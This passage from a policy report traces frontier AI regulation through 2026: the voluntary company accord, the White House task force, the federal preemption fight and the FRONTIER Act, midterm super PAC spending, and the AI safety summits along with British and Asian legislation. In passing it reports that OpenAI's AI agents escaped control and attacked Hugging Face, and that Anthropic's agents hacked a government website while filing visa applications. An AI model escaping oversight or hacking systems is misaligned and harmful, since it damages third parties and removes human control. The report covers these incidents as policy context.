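| Anthropic: a legal process for blocking unsafe releases | No power to block a release |
| OpenAI: mandatory national rules | Voluntary promises, which "it may make sense to codify" later |
| OpenAI: a duty in California law to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing | A promise to monitor models during training and deployment |
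| Anthropic: a shared industry standard for judging breaches of safeguards | Regular meetings to agree on standards and best practices |

The accord includes measures companies could take by themselves and omits those that required a government to bind them. The six companies disagreed about what they wanted, so this outcome can't be explained simply as industry getting its way. Two of the most important developers had said they wanted binding rules, but Musk and Zuckerberg had lobbied against a voluntary order in May and were unlikely to sign an accord in September that called for a mandatory one. Zuckerberg welcomed the accord as a significant step.

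Trump's own views probably mattered more. He had rejected calls for new regulation throughout, as The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* reported, and prioritized staying ahead of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the AI leaders' warnings about existential danger as alarmist and said the labs themselves had to accept responsibility. A company is in a weak position to ask for a law when officials think it should solve the problem itself.

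The outside audit is the most interesting part of the accord, because legislators in California and New York had removed audits from their bills after industry objected. Six companies have now promised one voluntarily. Their promise is much looser than the Illinois requirement, because the accord lets each company decide what counts as independent and doesn't require it to publish the results.

The promise could still help a future law pass. If the signatories hire auditors and the audits go smoothly, trade associations will find it hard to repeat the argument they made in Illinois, that nobody knows how to do such audits. If Malhotra and colleagues' results for officials apply here, the promise could also forestall a law, because the accord covers most of the leading American developers. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, which makes that slightly less likely.

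Outsiders will struggle to tell whether companies keep their word, as they struggled to with the 2023 pledges. If the signatories followed Wang and colleagues' advice to report progress within about six months, they would report by the end of March 2027.

### What has followed since October

On October 4, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it has 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. Counting from that meeting, the deadline is in mid-February 2027.

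The meeting commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI's risks, covering cybersecurity, biological dangers and control over models, but did not discuss new laws or rules. David Sacks chairs those advisers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Sacks had reportedly dismissed the May draft of Trump's order as "just something doomers wanted". He may have changed his mind since the summer, and the study will draw on outside experts, including Nobel laureates. Still, he is a surprising choice if the administration is preparing for stricter rules.

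The visa applications seem to have influenced officials more than the accord did. That week the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", which suggests they thought Anthropic had told them too late. Clayton went further on October 17. He cited the case as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, and said that a company whose product hacks a website is responsible for the hack, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

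This was a notable change of tone for an administration that had just chosen self-policing. The case was far less harmful than the attack on Hugging Face, but the affected website belonged to the federal government. Governments may act sooner on failures that reach their own systems, whoever discloses them. A single case can't establish that, and by then officials also had three more months of incidents to consider.

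Congress may be next to examine what AI companies disclose. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party's oversight plans include how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Members of both parties have also formed an AI safety caucus in the House to assess the causes of serious incidents and inform Congress's response. Several bills would make reporting compulsory.

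Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence and one of the task force's vice chairs, is responsible for building the federal reporting system. It is supposed to give the government early warning of hacks, breaches and failed safeguards. If reporting stays voluntary, developers will have to decide how much to disclose. Anthropic may not trust a system designed by an official of the department that labelled it a supply-chain risk, which gives it a reason to report as little as it can. A statute could at least specify what developers must report and what officials may do with the information.

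## Congress and the fight over a federal AI law

A federal law could require AI developers to report their failures, but it could also override the state laws that already require this. Federal law prevails when it conflicts with state law, and Congress can go further by barring states from regulating a subject at all. Both are forms of federal preemption, which has dominated the debate over a national AI law since 2025.

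Suppose a federal law required no audits, while Illinois required one a year. If Congress also barred states from regulating frontier developers, the Illinois requirement would no longer apply. Under floor preemption, it would still apply because it is stricter than the federal rule. If the federal law didn't address preemption, a court would have to decide whether the two laws conflict. They probably wouldn't, since a developer could obey both by hiring an auditor.

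The industry's case for preemption is that complying with many different state laws is expensive. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The bill count covers AI bills of every kind, very few of which concern frontier developers, so it is poor evidence of the cost of SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

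### Blocking state laws without replacing them

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, a large tax and spending package. The administration and the leading American developers other than Anthropic wanted preemption. Worker and consumer advocates objected that states would lose tools they were already using. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on the moratorium, and on July 1 the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. The margin probably overstates the opposition, because senators who favoured preemption had little reason to vote for a clause that was about to lose.

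Supporters tried again with the defence bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year, but that attempt failed too. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes opposition to the administration's campaign from Democrats and some Trump supporters, and a defence bill needs votes from both parties in the Senate.

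Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025, set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. The technology industry welcomed the order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, pointed out that a president can't repeal a state law. The administration could only sue states or withhold money, and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the money.

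In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Pressure from Washington still seems to have changed what some states did. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled. The timing alone doesn't show that the suits caused the rewrite, but the evidence from Utah is better. State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, had proposed a bill much like SB 53, which cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of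 the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which then died in the senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later unseated a state senator in a primary, with 69.5% of the vote.

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a short legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and asked Congress to preempt existing and future state laws. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, praised its emphasis on American leadership, while EPIC called it "light on protection". The framework was only a recommendation, and Congress had already refused preemption twice. By then, the states also had more laws to defend. In May, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) reported that major technology firms were lobbying harder for a national standard. One analyst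 in the article warned that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because the state laws differ.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a federal AI law in a discussion draft of June 4, 2026. It would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, disclose their risk assessments before releasing a model, and hire licensed auditors every six months. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day. The new duties and the main limits on states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

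Much of the federal draft came from the states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent verification among the draft's rules for frontier models. The first three were in California's SB 53, and Illinois legislators had just passed a bill that included audits.

The trade satisfied few people outside the small group of sponsors. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed it. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the preemption clause to get state measures struck down in court. The White House had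 been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted on the day of the release.

The draft also posed a practical problem because, as a single bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes how the draft's authors split it up. Eleven bills on subjects such as research and education cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The rules for frontier developers became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23.

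### What the FRONTIER Act took from companies and states

The table compares the July bill with company practice and with the state laws.

| Subject | Company practice | State law | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | About a dozen developers had published one | SB 53: publish one and follow it | The same, but it must meet federal minimum requirements |
| Report on each new model | Leading developers published system cards | SB 53: required | Required |
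| Incident reports | Frameworks often had no such duty | SB 53: within 15 days, but a stolen model counts only if someone dies or is injured | Required, and a stolen model counts even if nobody is hurt |
| Compliance audit | Some developers invited outside testers on their own terms | Illinois: yearly from 2028; none in California or New York | Yearly for large developers |
| Are the safeguards good enough? | The developer decides | The developer decides | A licensed outside body assesses the largest developers |
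| Suspending a model | Anthropic's pledge to pause, since dropped | No such power | The commerce secretary can order it |
| Largest fine | None | SB 53: $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying a suspension |

The framework and the model report passed most directly from companies to California law to the federal bill, but the bill would give the government more control over their content. Under California's SB 53, a developer largely decides what to commit to in its framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new under secretary of commerce set minimum requirements and review them every year, so a company could no longer comply with a framework that committed it to almost nothing.

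It also defines large developers differently from California's law. To qualify, a company must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the previous three years. A start-up with $100 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would be subject to the federal duties but not to California's strictest ones. If it had no revenue, neither would apply.

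The bill's rules on incidents go well beyond company practice and the state laws. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident even if no one is harmed, so a developer would have to report the theft of a dangerous model before criminals used it. Loss of control also counts, even if no one is injured. OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, though the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company could dispute what qualifies.

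The bill's audit requirements came mostly from state laws and their drafts, and little from company practice. The ordinary compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois, even in its wording about auditors' experience and financial interests. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, the bill adds a review by an independent verification organisation, which the government licenses to judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate. California's SB 813 uses the same term, so the two proposals probably share an origin among advocates of outside checks.

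These organisations would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. On the simplest reading, a model with benefits worth *B* would pass if

$$B > pL$$

where *p* is the probability of a catastrophe and *L* is the loss it would cause. Take a model expected to bring $10 billion in benefits, with a 0.5% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model passes. The bill doesn't prescribe this formula, and a verifier could give disasters extra weight. Still, the test would allow more danger from a more profitable model, which many people would find hard to accept when the profits go to one company and the danger falls on everyone.

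The bill gives verifiers some reason to be strict. The government must revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This penalty is more severe than any that auditors face in Illinois.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation, even though the June draft protected them, as do California and Illinois.

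### The power to suspend a model

Section 8 of the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order based on a preliminary finding. A final order would require a full written finding and last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Wilful violations would be crimes.

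No company had promised anything like this. Anthropic's pledge to pause left the decision to Anthropic, and the company later dropped the pledge. The closest state equivalent, SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, never became law.

A more likely influence is the export control directive that forced two Anthropic models offline in June. Section 8 is close to the law Anthropic requested in response, and it appeared six weeks later. This would be influence through advocacy rather than safety practice, but no published record shows that the sponsors got the idea from Anthropic.

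The section would also restrain the government, because it would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still use export controls by citing another reason, such as access by foreign nationals. But a developer that fears another sudden directive could reasonably prefer a suspension power with deadlines and a judge to the methods the administration already uses.

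### From a freeze on state laws to a floor

The sponsors narrowed preemption each time they revised their proposal. The June draft covered state laws on AI development generally, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The July bill barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Despite the word "new," the summary from Trahan's office lists existing laws as targets, namely SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

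The narrower clause won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had worried about state laws on subjects such as privacy and child safety but backed the revised bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, had also doubted the June draft but praised the new one in a statement on Capitol Releases. CCIA was not among the nine organisations whose praise Trahan's office published that month.

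On November 19, sixteen days after the midterm elections, Trahan released an outline that changed the clause to floor preemption, under which the federal law would override only less protective state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by November 29.

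A federal minimum standard may be hard to apply. A state could set a shorter reporting deadline than the federal law but define an incident more narrowly, so companies would report fewer events, but sooner. Congress or a court would have to decide whether the state law is more protective. A federal minimum would also give developers much less of the uniformity they wanted, since any state could still go further.

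The bill made little formal progress. A September copy of LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, with no later action. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. On December 2, Keith (2026) wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. No narrower statute on frontier safety had passed either. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs.

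Other members want to go further than anything companies have practised. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several proposals:

- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.
- Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, a duty that state legislators had abandoned after SB 1047.
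- The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents.

These bills make the FRONTIER Act look moderate, which could help its sponsors with companies that fear something worse.

### Industry money on both sides of the midterms

Two networks of political groups, both supported by AI company money, spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman among others, wanted light federal rules that would override state law. Public First wanted stricter regulation. Its donors included Anthropic, which announced a $20 million gift in February 2026, and Dario Amodei personally. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the totals.

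| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected to Congress | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

The super PAC network Leading the Future has a success rate of 85%, which is much less impressive than it looks because the network supported many candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of campaign finance records for The Intercept, found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

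The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. The Intercept counted $21.3 million from the two networks, about 42% of everything they spent on primaries. NDTV Profit reports a slightly higher total, with Leading the Future spending $8 million against Bores and Public First spending $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June. Leading the Future wanted that result, but it was outspent by almost two to one, so its money can't fully explain his loss. Bores said the spending had at least drawn attention to AI.

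In November the network did badly where races were close. Its largest bet was on Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Two committees, one from the network and another closely linked to it, spent $4.8 million on her campaign. She lost, although Trump had carried the state by 18 points two years earlier (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Republicans the network backed in Montana and North Carolina also lost, but Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat it had supported in his primary, kept his seat.

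Public First also had mixed results. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that several Republicans Public First supported lost. But the group helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, to Congress. Both are unlikely to want a federal law that overrides state AI laws.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding AI safety, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. That, rather than winning seats, may have been its main purpose. If so, the intimidation doesn't seem to have worked on Democrats. In September, three months after Bores lost, 107 House Democrats asked the speaker to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards.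 That same month, Brockman backed out of giving the network another $25 million.

### Voters, incidents or companies

Democrats won control of both houses, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. These results are strong evidence that AI mattered to voters, but weaker evidence that they wanted audits of frontier models, because the first question combined AI with data centres and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. The party opposing the president usually gains seats in midterms anyway.

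The election still best explains the shift to floor preemption. Trahan had kept some preemption in the bill through the summer, while she needed a Republican partner and a Republican speaker. Once Democrats had won the House, she could offer Obernolte less. The summer's incidents can't easily explain the timing, since they had been public for months before she changed the clause.

Incidents probably mattered more to what the bills cover. When Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, helped introduce the FRONTIER Act, she cited OpenAI's escaped agents as a reason for it in a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The incidents can't have inspired the whole bill, because the June draft already contained incident reporting and audits, but they closely match the later proposals on hacking liability and wider reporting. They also gave Republicans who dislike regulation a specific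 failure to point to.

Companies had the most influence on the federal bill's wording, and their frameworks, by way of California, became its basic structure. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, named disclosure, transparency and outside audits as subjects on which large developers and safety advocates already partly agreed, which makes those sections easier to pass. Companies had the least success with preemption. After a year and a half of lobbying, those that wanted to escape stricter state laws had seen the leading House bill change from a freeze on state laws to a federal minimum that states could exceed. Resistance to preemption also began before the incidents or the election. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against it before Leading the Future existed and before any AI agent had attacked Hugging Face.

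A federal law is still not guaranteed. Even if Democrats vote together, they will need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Trump has rejected new regulation, and if every member votes, overriding a veto would take 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Democrats also have to agree among themselves, and some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. At the December 1 debate that Keith covered, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within a year, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, did not expect the president to sign one by then. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted it would be comprehensive. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his own bill in Utah in the coming session.

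## AI safety summits and the laws of the countries that took part

While Congress argued over state laws, governments met regularly to discuss the dangers of AI. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and three more followed. By December 2026, South Korea had a binding law covering the largest models, and Japan had a law without penalties. Canada's bill had lapsed, and Britain had still not introduced the frontier AI bill its government promised in 2024.

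### What governments agreed

At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration did not commit anyone to legislate. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and participants commissioned an international scientific report on AI risks, led by Yoshua Bengio. Four major developers also agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given the British institute this access by late April 2024.

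Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit in May 2024. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the leaders of ten countries and the EU affirmed "international cooperation and dialogue", again without promising laws. Ministers agreed to support further editions of the scientific report, according to the British government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

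Jackson (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, counted risk thresholds, the points at which a model would become too dangerous, among the summit's breakthroughs. But Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the thresholds would be decided in France. The Paris summit of February 2025 did not set any. About 60 countries signed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused.

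India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, including the United States, China and Britain. Companies there mainly promised to publish data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Support grew as the summits' focus moved away from the dangers that had prompted the first one.

### The promises companies made in Seoul

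The summits' most specific product was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed in Seoul. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that others had joined by February 2025, bringing the total to 20. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) describes three outcomes that companies should achieve: managing severe risks, being accountable for doing so, and being open about how they do it.

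Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the start of the Paris summit. The framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

Governments obtained these promises from companies through diplomacy, so company practice and diplomacy both deserve some credit for whatever the promises achieved. Most of the content came from companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks with capability thresholds in 2023. CSIS suggests that the commitments are light-touch because of negotiations with AI firms in the weeks before the summit. Governments added a deadline and persuaded many more companies to take part.

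METR's tracker *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025.

| Position in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Published one afterwards | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
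| Published none | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The first three companies provide little evidence of the summit's effect, although Google DeepMind published its framework only four days beforehand and may have been preparing for it. Nine of the other 17 published a framework. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit or as it opened, though xAI's was only a draft. That timing is hard to explain without the deadline. Nvidia was late, since METR still listed its framework as missing in March.

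This is good evidence that diplomacy changed what companies published, but weaker evidence that it made them safer. METR does not endorse the documents it lists, and critics noticed that some frameworks let a company depart from its safeguards if competitors were doing worse. In 2026, Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause, which is hard to reconcile with its promises in Seoul. No government penalised Anthropic or the companies that published nothing.

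The commitments probably affected American law through the companies. New York's legislators argued for the RAISE Act on the grounds that major developers had already promised to write safety plans. They most likely meant the Seoul commitments, because the 2023 White House pledges did not require such plans. California would probably have had fewer frameworks to draw on for SB 53 without the Paris deadline. But the EU's code of practice would have required frameworks from its signatories a few months later, so the summit may only have led many of these companies to publish sooner.

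### Britain's missing bill

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, said a week before it that Britain would not rush to regulate AI. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and won the election of July 2024. That month, the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said ministers remained "committed to bringing forward AI legislation", according to PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025), an opinion article urging the government to deliver the legislation.

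In November Kyle said the bill would make companies' existing voluntary agreements legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an independent body. Passing it would have written the Seoul commitments almost directly into law. Two years later the government had not introduced the bill.

The Guardian, citing anonymous Labour sources, reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay aligned with the Trump administration and because they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. The government's other decisions that month support this account. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement on the same day that Vice President Vance attacked excessive AI regulation there. Three days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government denied that it had rejected the statement to please Washington,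 saying the text was too vague on global governance and too weak on national security.

The government also faced a domestic dispute with musicians, publishers and many members of the House of Lords over whether developers could train models on copyrighted work. By June 2025 ministers wanted a larger bill covering both copyright and safety, which delayed any law by at least another year. When the government replaced Kyle that September, City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* described growing criticism of Labour for failing to deliver binding rules.

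Ministers then stopped promising a date. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, answered a request for a timetable by saying that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions" (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). The next month Narayan wrote that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. France, Germany and Italy had taken a similar position in 2023, when they opposed the EU's rules for models.

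The government began to cite the institute's work in answer to demands for a law. Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025) records Narayan telling MPs that December that the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a July debate on AI legislation in which the minister in the Lords cited the institute's work along with a "regulation for growth Bill". Its testing depends on the companies' cooperation, so the institute may have forestalled a law by making voluntary cooperation look more like regulation. However, no public evidence shows that ministers would have legislated without the institute.

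### The protest over Gemini 2.5 Pro

British parliamentarians tried to hold Google to its Seoul commitments. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public on March 25, 2025. It published a short safety document about three weeks later, and a fuller one more than a month after the release. In August, 60 parliamentarians from both houses signed an open letter organised by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. The signatories accused Google of breaking its commitments and asked it to publish safety results by a fixed deadline whenever it released a model.

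Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments. It had called the March version experimental and said it would provide full documentation when the model became generally available. Google could make this defence because the Seoul text required companies to be transparent but set no deadline for each release. The complaint was still reasonable, since people could use an experimental model in much the same way as a finished one.

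The protest did not lead to a British law or an official finding against Google. That November, Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it released the model. The letter may have contributed to that, but so may the EU's duties on developers, which had begun in August, and the reporting duty in California's SB 53, which Newsom had signed in September. Wiener had added the California duty to the bill in July, before the letter, so the letter can't have inspired it.

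### How the question returned in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face put the British government under pressure again. On September 4, 2026, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan, by then a minister attending cabinet, to explain the government's position (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan's update to Parliament three days later listed no frontier AI bill. On September 8, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligent AI, though it was exploring narrower measures.

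Around the time of Labour's autumn conference, Narayan argued that such a ban already existed in effect. He said that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) quotes the lawyer John Buyers, who thought Narayan had overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work in Britain risks being sued by the copyright owners, but may lawfully train on material it owns or has licensed. Narayan's argument also leaves out Britain's main problem, which is that people there use powerful models that companies have built elsewhere.

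By October 12, ministers were considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already in Parliament, could cover loss of control over AI and the reporting of near misses, Narayan (2026) announced in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. The bill protects services such as hospitals and power supplies. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the announcement created "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She also suspected that any reporting duty might fall on the hospitals and power companies that suffered an attack, not on the developers.

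A week later the government proposed an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment would help the government learn how AI-related incidents happen, and that further rules and a consultation would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect developers anywhere in the world, require tests and impose sanctions if an essential service relied on their models. Jack Miller of the security company HelmGuard thought it far too weak (Miller, in *Cyber security*). He described it as a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, with near misses reported voluntarily, if at all. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to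 write to her.

Both could be right, since a law can give ministers wide powers that they barely use. Miller's company sells protection against this kind of risk, but his point about near misses is good, as the visa applications by Anthropic's agents showed.

Miller writes that many people see the Hugging Face attack as the reason for the clause. The timing supports that explanation, and no summit agreement required the clause. At the start of December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the bill "upcoming", so even this narrow measure was not yet in force.

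### Why Washington matters so much to Britain

Britain has a practical reason to stay on good terms with the American government. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from the latest models, and that the British institute had since resumed its tests. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had worked with developers and the American government to "retain" access, a word that makes the interruption sound less serious. In both accounts, American officials can stop the institute from testing the latest models, which is its main job. A minister considering a law that the American government disliked would have to consider that risk.

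Companies can also hold back their products. Smith cites GovAI research that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She presents this as a drawback of regulation, but Britain had no frontier AI law, so most of the British figure must have other causes, such as privacy rules or commercial choices. Even if the AI Act caused the whole difference between Britain and the EU, which is unlikely, it would account for only four percentage points.

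The British case therefore shows diplomacy discouraging legislation. Labour had a set of promises from the Seoul summit to codify, but the relationship with Washington gave it a reason to wait. Companies' preferences were similar to Washington's, and the available evidence doesn't separate the effects of the two.

### South Korea, Japan and Canada

The other three governments attended the same early summits and founded safety institutes in 2024, but their laws went in different directions.

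| Country | Voluntary promises | Law | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Seoul commitments, agreements on testing | Frontier AI bill, promised in July 2024 | Not introduced by December 2026 |
| South Korea | Seoul commitments, signed by Naver and Samsung | AI Basic Act | Passed December 26, 2024; in force January 22, 2026 |
| Japan | G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | AI Promotion Act | Passed May 28, 2025 |
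| Canada | National code for generative AI, September 2023 | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Introduced June 2022; lapsed January 6, 2025 |

South Korea is the most plausible case of a summit helping to produce a law, since its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act seven months after the Seoul meeting. The act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. It also gives a legal basis to the AI safety institute that the government had promised at the summit.

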